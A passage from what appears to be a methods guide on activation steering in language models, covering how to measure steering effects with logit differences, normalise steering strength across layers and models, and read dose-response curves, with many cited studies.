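The logit difference can grow because the target token becomes more likely or because the comparison token becomes less likely. Suppose "Paris" and "Tokyo" both start at a probability of 0.02, and steering lowers "Paris" to 0.01 and "Tokyo" to 0.00018. The logit difference rises from 0 to $\log(0.01/0.00018)$, or about 4. That is twice the effect of the Paris-specific vector in the first table, even though this vector halved the probability of "Paris". Recording the target's own log-odds as well would show this drop, since they fell by 0.7.

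Heimersheim and Nanda describe a common way for this to happen in patching experiments. The model usually starts out confident in the wrong answer, so any damage that flattens the distribution makes that answer less likely and improves the logit difference. In steering, the risk is greatest when the control token starts out more likely than the target. If "Tokyo" has a probability of 4% and "Paris" 1%, a vector that made every token equally likely would raise the logit difference by 1.4. Choosing prompts where the two cities start out equally likely removes this particular error, though it would not have helped in the earlier example.

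Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, found a real case of this by reporting the two sides separately. For each behaviour, they took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each continuation in Llama 2 7B Chat, rescaling the values so that behaviours could be compared. They focused on the continuations where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest.

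A vector meant to make the model short-sighted lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05, as intended, but also lowered the matching ones by 0.02. The gap between them widened by 0.03 even though short-sighted behaviour became less likely. Another method, aimed at truthfulness, raised the truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered the false ones by the same amount. If only the gap were recorded, the first vector would seem to have the same kind of effect as the second method, only weaker.

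### Targets with several spellings or synonyms

A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space, and perhaps for "PARIS" too. If a vector moves probability from one of these to another, a researcher who records only one of them will see an effect where the concept has not changed. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the variants. For a target set $S$ and a control set $C$, the corresponding logit difference is

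$$\text{LD}(S, C) = \log\sum_{y\in S} e^{z_y} - \log\sum_{y\in C} e^{z_y}$$

The softmax denominator cancels here as well.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses a different formula for much larger sets of words. It studies whether models expect a living agent or an inanimate cause after a phrase such as "The bridge was inspected by the". No single word is the right answer, and relying on any one word would bias the result, since a sentence about a ship favours "captain" over "lawyer". They therefore average the logits of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtract the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

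Averaging logits gives every word the same weight, however improbable it is. Suppose a two-token target set contains "Paris" at 2% and "paris" at 0.001%, and a vector raises only the second, to 0.1%. The average log-probability of the set rises by 2.3, but the logarithm of the summed probability rises by just 0.05. The sum is the better choice for spelling variants, because the model needs to produce only one of them. An average suits Punzo and colleagues, who want to measure a broad preference across a category. They also tried averaging only the highest-scoring words in each set, and averaging probabilities instead of logits. They settled on averaging the logits of all the words, partly because the probability scores fell within a narrow range.

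Synonyms are harder to handle than spellings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different ways of expressing the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. A model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability because most of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not among the options. Similarly, even a vector that represents Paris might raise the probability of "France", or of "the" as the start of "the French capital", and leave less for "Paris".

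"Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) proposes dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a generic phrase from the same kind of task. For example, an answer's probability after "The man broke his toe because" is divided by its probability after "because" alone. This ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so answers are no longer penalised for rare wording. On one set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model chose the right answer 33% of the time by raw probability and 58% by this ratio. On a dataset about continuing a passage, the ratio did slightly worse, with 54% correct compared with 58% for raw probability.

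The change in log-probability under steering has the same form, with the unsteered run in place of the generic phrase. If a vector makes "Paris" and "the French capital" both three times as likely, the change in log-probability is the same for both, whereas the change in probability is larger for whichever was more likely before steering. But if the vector boosts the synonyms much more than "Paris", the probability of "Paris" can still fall, and the only way to catch this is to check which tokens gained the most.

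The probability of a single token can be misleading. In an example from Pres and colleagues, the short-sightedness vector had a large effect that neither the model's written answer nor the probability of the token it chose revealed. They offered the model a new car now or a better one in a year. With steering, it wrote that it preferred "the latter option", which suggested that the vector had failed, and the probability of "latter" rose from 31% to 39%. But the probability of "immediate" also reached 39%, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together made up 55%. None of the three had been among the ten most likely tokens before steering.

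Adding tokens to the target set does not solve every problem, because a high total probability does not show which tokens in the set became more likely. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues make the corresponding point about multiple-choice questions in the title of their paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Researchers should also fix the set before they see the results, because they can always find some related words whose probability rose.

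### Targets of several tokens and whole responses

Many names take more than one token. The probability of the sequence is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

If the tokenizer splits "New York" into " New" and " York", the probability of "New York" is the probability of " New" multiplied by the probability of " York" given " New". The researcher measures the second probability by appending " New" to the prompt. The first probability alone is not enough because it also includes continuations such as "New Zealand" and "New Orleans".

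The product isn't quite the probability of a word. In GPT-style tokenizers, a token such as " Paris" marks where a word begins but not where it ends, so its probability includes every longer word that starts with it, such as "Parisian" if the tokenizer splits that word into " Paris" and "ian". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all words, computed as plain products, can add up to more than one. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give the correction. With $s$ the tokens of the word $w$, $x$ the context and $B$ the set of tokens that begin a new word,

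$$p(w \mid x) = p(s \mid x)\;\frac{\sum_{b\in B} p(b \mid x, s)}{\sum_{b\in B} p(b \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends after $s$, and the denominator is the probability that a new word starts after the context. Applying the correction to two earlier linguistic analyses changed the measured quantities significantly, but the conclusions held. In a steering experiment, the fraction appears in both the steered and unsteered runs, so it cancels from the change in log-probability unless the vector alters it. A Paris vector could well alter the fraction by making "Parisian" more likely. Models also assign some probability to unusual ways of splitting a word, such as " Par" followed by "is", and an exact calculation would include their probability.

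When the target is a whole response, its log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses usually score lower. Steering effects also add up across tokens. If a vector raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a 20-token response gains 2 and a 100-token response gains 10. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.1 for both, but it also gives 0.1 for a 20-token response in which the token "Paris" gained 2 and nothing else changed. When the two responses in a comparison differ in length, reporting both the total and the average avoids having to choose between these distortions. A plot of the change at each token shows whether the effect is spread across the response or concentrated in a few tokens.

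Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole responses because some behaviours, such as answering in verse, have no single token that could serve as a target. They pair prompts with contrasting responses $r^+$ and $r^-$, intervene on one attention head at a time, and compute

$$\log p(r^+ \mid x;\ \text{intervention}) - \log p(r^- \mid x;\ \text{intervention})$$

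This is a logit difference extended to whole texts. It does not divide by length or subtract the value without the intervention. Neither omission matters much for ranking heads on the same pairs of responses, because the lengths and the starting preference are the same for every head. To measure the size of a steering effect, however, a researcher would have to subtract the unsteered value.

They then steered only the top-ranked heads in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, targeting refusal, sycophancy and verse. A language model judged the resulting texts, and a text counted as a success only if it got full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all settings, two ways of choosing heads by this score succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two baselines, which chose heads with probes or at random. A third version of their method, which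 disabled heads instead of patching them, did worse than both baselines. The likelihood of a prepared response therefore does predict what a steered model will write, but only weakly. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama 2 might never have written anything like them.

### What to report

For a single-token target, the two logits and the logarithm of the softmax denominator from each run are enough to compute every measure except the KL divergence. Saving these in 32-bit precision is safer than saving probabilities. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, a probability of 0.9986 rounds to 1 and its log-odds become infinite.

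For the Paris vector, the change in logit difference is the natural main result to report because it accounts for the control. Braun defines a vector's effect size as this change, and Tan and colleagues based their steerability slope on the same quantity. The changes in log-odds of "Paris" and "Tokyo" should appear separately beside it, so that a reader can distinguish promoting the target from suppressing the control. The probabilities before and after steering show whether the effect is large enough to change what the model writes, and the KL divergence computed without "Paris" shows how much the rest of the distribution has changed.

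Heimersheim and Nanda likewise recommend computing many readouts, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. They consider agreement among readouts stronger evidence than any single one, and they trust the logit difference most when the readouts disagree. For steering, that preference should apply only if the target itself went up. Because five readouts give five chances of a good result, the researcher should choose which one to report as the main result, along with the layer and strength, before running the scoring prompts.

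## Setting the strength in comparable units

In the formula $h' = h + \alpha v$, the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. It means little on its own, because the size of the added term $\alpha v$ also depends on the length of the vector $v$, and the term's effect depends on the length of the activation $h$. Both lengths differ between layers and between models.

### Why equal coefficients are unequal doses

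Adding a steering vector $v$ with coefficient $\alpha$ moves the activation by a distance of $|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert$, so a longer vector moves it further at the same coefficient. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared refusal vectors in two 8-billion-parameter models. In one model, the vectors' lengths ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, but the distance needed to switch the median prompt between refusal and compliance varied little. Ranking these vectors by coefficient would have made the longest ones look more efficient simply because of their length.

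Activation lengths vary even more. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, though the pattern of growth differs even between models of the same family. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that Llama-8B needed coefficients of 5 to 25, far lower than those for Qwen-7B, whose activations are generally longer. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and a coefficient of 2 in a Llama model amounted to the same fraction of each model's activation length and had similar effects.

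A researcher who ignores differences in activation scale between models can mistake a push that is too small for a direction that does not work. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured the typical distance between groups of medical concepts in activation space, which was 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B. A push that steered Qwen was 2% of the typical distance in Gemma. It changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, while a random vector changed 12. At 55% of the typical distance, steering changed 118 answers and the predicted effect appeared. The paper recommends reporting the number of changed answers beside each effect, so that readers can recognise when a push was too weak to steer the model.

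In most current models, the normalisation that comes before the unembedding also comes before every attention and feed-forward step, so relative length matters throughout the network. Leaving out learned weights, a common version is

$$\mathrm{norm}(h+\alpha v) = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$$

with $n$ the number of dimensions. Let $c = |\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ be the push as a fraction of the activation's length. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, the sum is $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ times as long as $h$. Dividing by that length leaves the original activation at $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ of its former size and the vector at $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. For $c = 0.1$ these are 0.995 and 0.10, for $c = 1$ both are 0.71, and for $c = 4$ they are 0.24 and 0.97. Only the ratio $c$ matters here, and a strong push also shrinks everything that the activation held before.

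Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that when the vector is added at every position, the logits approach those of the normalised vector alone as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit, the prompt has no effect on them.

Equal ratios still don't guarantee equal effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and those at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 largely restored its effect, so the normalisation had been limiting that effect.

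### Four units of strength

As before, $u$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the class means. The standard deviation of the coordinate $u\cdot h$ over ordinary text is $s_u$. Each unit suits a different question:

| Unit | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Constant length | $h' = h + a\,u$ | Which of several directions has the larger effect at one layer of one model? |
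| Fraction of the residual norm | $h' = h + c\lVert h\rVert u$ | How do layers or models respond to a push of the same relative size? |
| Distance between class means | $h' = h + k(\mu^+-\mu^-)$ | What does a push as large as the natural difference between the texts do? |
| Natural spread | $h' = h + t\,s_u\,u$ | How unusual does the push make the activation? |

The units can disagree about which doses are equal. In this made-up example, a researcher adds a push of length 10 to two models:

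| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | 50 | 400 |
| Distance between class means | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation along $u$ | 4 | 20 |
| Push of 10, as a fraction of the norm | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Push of 10, in class-mean distances | 1 | 0.25 |
| Push of 10, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 0.5 |

To match the steering strength used in model A, model B needs a strength of 80 if strength is measured relative to the residual norm, 40 if it is measured relative to the distance between class means, and 50 if it is measured relative to the natural spread of activations. If B responds less than A at 40 but more at 80, the choice of unit determines whether B counts as less steerable.

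**Residual norm.** This unit has several versions. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the push to the length of each token's own activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives all vectors at a layer the same length and reports

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert \tilde v\rVert}{r}$$

where $\tilde v$ is the rescaled vector and $r$ the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses the length of the average activation instead. That length is smaller than the average length, because activations pointing in different directions partly cancel. The choice of tokens matters as well. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has an unusual activation length, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric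 Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, so including it can distort the average.

This unit appears to track side effects. Across 56 interventions in four models, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between $\eta$ and the increase in prediction loss on Wikipedia text. The correlation with the drop in accuracy on maths problems was 0.57.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a fear direction, argues for measuring strength in units of the distance between class means. At the layers it steers, the residual norm was about 244 to 391, while the means for fearful and neutral scenes were 33 to 59 apart. A push of one residual norm would have been roughly seven times that distance.

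But this distance depends on the texts. Paris texts probably differ more from neutral texts than from texts about Madrid, so the baseline changes the size of the unit. Sampling noise also lengthens it. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ independent texts in the two classes and the same covariance $\Sigma$ within each, the expected squared length of the measured difference is

$$\lVert \delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

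where $\delta$ is the true difference. With only a few texts per class, much of the vector's length can be noise.

**Natural spread.** *Rule vs.Consequence* found that 94.2% of the steered activation's dimensions stayed within three standard deviations of their unsteered means. This check can miss large shifts because it treats each dimension separately. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Moving every dimension by 1 shifts each by only one standard deviation, but the combined push has length 64. The standard deviation along the push's direction $u$ is still 1, so the activation has moved 64 standard deviations along $u$. Computing the spread along $u$ itself avoids this error.

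Aparin and Gaintseva object to using any single number for strength, because an added vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. They suggest setting the two separately and specifying direction by the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and $u$. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, the tangent of the angle the activation turns through is $c$. In seven models, a probe could read concepts about as well from activations scaled to length one as from the original activations, but length alone was almost useless. Length still affected output quality. At a cosine of 0.7, making the steered activation 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect.

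### The audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how the choice of units and settings affects a scientific conclusion. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built each direction from about three to eight sentences in English and Chinese, minus the average of ten neutral sentences. One of their concept pairs was Paris and Tokyo. They measured how much steering on neutral prompts raised the log-probability of words such as "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel" relative to words for the control concept.

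An initial, simpler pipeline used the raw difference of means, a fixed coefficient and layer, and the probability of the target's first token. In five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the steering effect grew steadily with model size. A researcher could easily have reported that steerability emerges as models grow.

Wu, Zhao and Chen object that the raw injection ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear dependence on model size. Larger models therefore received different relative doses, but not consistently larger ones, so the units alone cannot easily explain a steady rise with model size. The raw pipeline can also be defended, because a fixed coefficient on a raw difference of means gives every model the same dose in class-mean distances, another reasonable unit and the one *FearCaut-Qwen* uses on purpose.

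The corrected pipeline set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm and chose the layer and strength using held-out concepts. It used 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. The effect was significantly positive in all five models, and its slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73).

They also counted the share of concepts that passed all their tests, which included controls with random directions and with the control concept's own direction:

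| Qwen3 model | Pass-rate, fixed setting | Pass-rate, held-out setting | Average effect, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

The fixed setting, at two-thirds of the model's depth and a strength of one residual norm, makes steerability seem to collapse in larger models. The rates at this setting are all multiples of one eighth, apart from rounding, which suggests they come from the audit's initial set of eight concepts. If so, the difference between 0.50 and 0.25 is two concepts, and some of the erratic pattern may be chance.

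To find the cause of the apparent growth, Wu, Zhao and Chen tested raw and normalised units with both fixed and held-out settings. None of the four combinations had a significant trend. Raw units with a fixed setting gave a slope of +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62), and normalised units with held-out settings gave +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). They conclude that the growth required raw units, the first-token probability and the fixed setting together, so correcting any one of them removes it.

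The decomposition supports only part of this. It shows that the trend loses significance once the readout is corrected, but this evidence is weak because the interval for raw units and a fixed setting barely includes zero. Since all four combinations used the corrected readout, the decomposition does not show what happens when a researcher keeps the first-token probability and corrects only the units or only the setting.

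The main analysis cannot rule out a moderate rise in the effect with model size. Its intervals include a slope of +0.73 per doubling of parameters. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters is about 4.5 doublings, so that slope would add 3.3 to an effect that averages about 12. By the audit's estimate, excluding a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

The uncertainty about how model size affects steerability in general is even larger. The main interval comes from resampling concepts, so it leaves out chance differences between the five models, which were trained separately. An ordinary regression through the five average effects in the table gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but a 95% interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. The second interval in the decomposition is almost as wide, which Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute to using three prompts per concept instead of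 six. These results are compatible with steerability rising, falling or staying flat as models grow.

In the five models with 24 billion parameters or more, the effect was also significantly positive, ranging from +4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to +22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. The effect in Qwen3-32B was +4.9, well below that in the 14B model, but the comparison is unreliable because the researchers tried fewer layers and strengths on the large models. Running Qwen3-32B at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision made little difference.

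### Choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts

For the main analysis, Wu, Zhao and Chen tried five strengths at each of three layers, for a total of 15 operating points. They divided the 24 concepts into four groups, found the operating point with the largest average effect on three of the groups, and scored the fourth group at that point. They repeated this for each group, so every concept was scored at an operating point chosen using only the other three groups.

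A researcher with only a Paris vector can do the same by building vectors for cities such as Madrid, Rome and Cairo, choosing the setting on those and then scoring Paris. Concepts that serve as each other's controls should stay in the same group. Researchers can instead tune each concept separately on held-out prompts, as Xenos and colleagues did with three-fold cross-validation. This lets the strength vary by concept, but it does not test whether a setting works for a new concept.

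When the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid. For all five Qwen3 models, the best layer tested was the deepest, at about 80% of the model's depth (the others were at 40% and 60%).

The strengths tested ranged from 0.25 to 4 times the residual norm. But in an example from the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote fluently about Paris at 0.2, while at 0.35 it just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The example covers only one prompt in a different model, steered during text generation, but it suggests that most of the strengths tested were too high for a model to write coherently. Other studies used weaker steering. *Rule vs.Consequence* steered Qwen at about 0.14 times the residual norm, and *FearCaut-Qwen* settled on about 0.07.

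Choosing the strength with the largest effect, without limiting the loss of quality, therefore risks choosing one that breaks the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. *FearCaut-Qwen* applied such a limit to a task in which the model named the emotion in a picture. Accuracy had to stay at or above 85% of its unsteered level, and the target emotion could make up no more than 80% of the answers. Without these limits, a model that answered "fear" to every picture would have counted as a success. Fear passed at half a class-mean distance in either direction, but sadness did not pass at any strength tested.

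### Why the best cell overstates the effect

Choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates a real effect, just as it can make pure noise look like an effect. Suppose all 15 operating points have a true effect of 1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best result will average about 1.87, while a fresh measurement at the same operating point will average 1. In practice, neighbouring operating points share some of their noise, which reduces the inflation, and one that is truly much better than the rest will usually still score highest. The inflation also distorts comparisons between models, because a model measured with more noise or over a larger grid is more likely to get a high score by chance.

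With enough data, the problem can nearly disappear. Raj chose layers and coefficients on validation questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. Across 109 interventions, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Side effects were harder to predict. Under the strictest limit, a loss of at most one percentage point on three general benchmarks, 23 of 24 interventions kept their behavioural effect on new data, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Raj notes that the test required statistical confidence, so some of these failures may reflect limited data rather than real losses.

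Rerunning the best setting on new samples removes only part of the inflation caused by selecting it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can detect steering. They searched over layers and strengths with 500 samples per setting, or about 16 for each of 32 concepts, then reran each model's best setting with 250 samples per concept. The new samples correct for luck in the first 500, but they don't show how well the setting works for other concepts, because the search used the same 32.

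Whatever unit researchers choose, they should also report the raw coefficient, the vector's length, the average residual norm and the standard deviation along the direction, all at the chosen layer. If the vector is a difference of means, readers can use these four numbers to convert the strength into any of the other units.

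## Reading the effect across strengths

Researchers run the same prompts at several strengths and plot the results as a dose-response curve, because one measurement can't show how the effect changes with strength. If the Paris vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 at a single strength, its effect might be weak at every strength, strong at others but small at this one, or already past its peak.

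Measurements of the vector alone can't replace this sweep. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour. It warns against using such statistics to choose a coefficient in advance.

The sweep should include zero, which gives the unsteered baseline, and negative strengths, which should lower the logit difference if the direction favours Paris over Tokyo. Several strengths should be close to zero, where the effect is most likely to be proportional to strength.

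### The simplest prediction

Suppose the vector shifts the logit of each token $y$ by $\alpha M(y)$, where $M(y)$ is a constant for that token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it treats the step from activations to logits as approximately linear. The softmax then gives

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{\alpha M(k)}}$$

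Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before the usual rescaling. For a target $t$ and a control $c$, the denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_\alpha(t)}{p_\alpha(c)} = \log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_0(c)} + \alpha\,[M(t) - M(c)]$$

The logit difference is therefore linear in $\alpha$. If the target and control were the only possible answers, the probability of the target would follow an S-shaped curve.

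Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this rule in a toy model. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more probable after contexts from its own concept than after any others. The model assigns each context a vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, with no layers or normalisation in between, and it has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Its logits are then the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant for each context. Adding the difference of means shifts a token's logit by

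$$M(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(y\mid x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(y\mid x_i)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the $n$ positive and $n$ negative contexts used to build the vector. If "Paris" always had a probability of 8% after the positive contexts and 1% after the negative ones, $M$ would be $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A strength of 1 would then multiply its probability by eight before the rescaling.

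The probability of a single target token can still rise and then fall. Its slope is

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(y)\,\big[M(y) - \bar M_\alpha\big]$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, so this average rises with $\alpha$. Once it exceeds a token's own $M$, that token becomes less probable. Only the tokens with the very highest $M$ keep gaining.

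In this made-up example, "Paris" has $M = 2$, "Parisian" has $M = 3$, and all other tokens, including "Tokyo", have $M = 0$:

| Strength | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Parisian" | Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.0005% | −2 |
| 0 | 2% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.9% | 4 |
| 3 | 82% | 8.2% | 6 |
| 4 | 78% | 21% | 8 |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 12 |

The logit difference rises steadily, while the probability of "Paris" peaks at a strength of about 3.3. The combined probability of the two words never falls. Likewise, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their toy model the total probability of the target concept always increases with strength, along a roughly S-shaped curve.

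They also proved that for small strengths, the model's average prediction loss on its training text rises with the square of the strength. The linear term is zero because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small strength therefore doubles the change in logit difference but quadruples the increase in loss.

Curves measured in 11 real models, with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly matched the shapes the toy model predicts. For 12 concepts, including joy and evil, the researchers tracked tokens that became highly probable at a very large strength. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell as the strength increased, and a few kept rising. But the tokens that came to dominate generally had the highest $M$ only when the vector was added at the final layer. At middle layers, the toy model predicts the shape of the curves better than it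 predicts which tokens will dominate.

One experiment measured the probability of a whole concept by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and having a language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but results were worse at early layers. In Gemma 3 1B, the measured probability of the concept "evil" rose, dipped and rose again as strength increased. The judge had accepted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed much of the early rise. Measuring the probabilities of fixed tokens avoids this problem because it doesn't require a judge.

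### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrive at the same S-shaped curve by treating the model as if it were weighing up whether a concept applies. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. With $p$ the probability of an answer that fits the concept and $N$ the number of examples,

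$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds without steering, and $a$ is how much they change per unit of strength. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how evidence accumulates as examples are added, and each further example usually adds less.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set about a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The model had to say whether it would make a given statement, and "yes" fitted the persona for half the questions. Before the question, the prompt contained 0 to 128 examples, which were similar questions with answers that fitted the persona. They combined 25 example counts with 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, and sampled 100 prompts for each combination.

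The four constants were fitted to the average probabilities and then used to predict the results at strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model was already likely to claim, such as an interest in science.

The equation also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not:

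$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\alpha+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

With made-up values of $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, reaching the crossover point takes 16 examples without steering but only 4 when steering adds 2 to the log-odds. Across the real datasets, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

These high correlations come from a fairly easy test. Of the 33 strengths, 21 were spaced only 0.1 apart, between −1 and 1, so predicting the probability at a held-out strength mostly meant interpolating between close neighbours. The S-shape held only from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability returned to about 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. The main analysis concentrates on strengths where the response kept moving in one direction, which favours an S-shaped fit.

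The stronger evidence for adding the two effects together in log-odds is that a single constant $a$ described the effect of steering well across very different numbers of examples. This doesn't show that the model holds beliefs, because any mechanism that adds a constant to the log-odds would produce the same curves. The fit also uses averages, so it doesn't show that the vector has the same effect on every prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the effect often differs between prompts.

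### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues summarise a dose-response curve by fitting a straight line to it. If $L_i$ is the mean logit difference over all prompts at strength $\alpha_i$, and a bar marks an average over the strengths, steerability is the least-squares slope

$$s = \frac{\sum_i(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)(L_i-\bar L)}{\sum_i(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

The seven strengths ran from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Each strength multiplies the raw difference between the class means, so $s$ is the change in logit difference when the activation is shifted by the distance between those means.

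For these seven strengths, the formula simplifies to

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_i \alpha_i L_i$$

The unsteered point doesn't affect the slope, which depends only on how results at each positive strength differ from those at the matching negative strength. If adding and subtracting the vector raise the logit difference equally, the slope is zero. This is useful because a change that doesn't depend on the vector's sign is poor evidence for the direction.

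The slope can also be near zero for a vector that works well at moderate strengths. In this made-up example, the effect of vector A rises and then falls, while vector B barely does anything:

| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.07 |
| Vector B | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

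Vectors A and B have the same steerability over the full range of strengths, but between −0.5 and 0.5, A has a slope of 2, about 28 times that of B. The share of variance that the fitted line explains, $R^2$, is about 0.003 for A and almost 1 for B. Reporting $R^2$ beside the slope, or showing the curve, would keep readers from concluding that the two vectors behave alike.

A low slope can also come from a badly estimated direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the same slope in six newer models on 38 multiple-choice datasets. They compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes:

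$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu^+-\mu^-\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Datasets and layers with a higher ratio tended to have a higher slope, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82 in the six models. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. This suggests that some concepts appear hard to steer because the training texts give a noisy vector.

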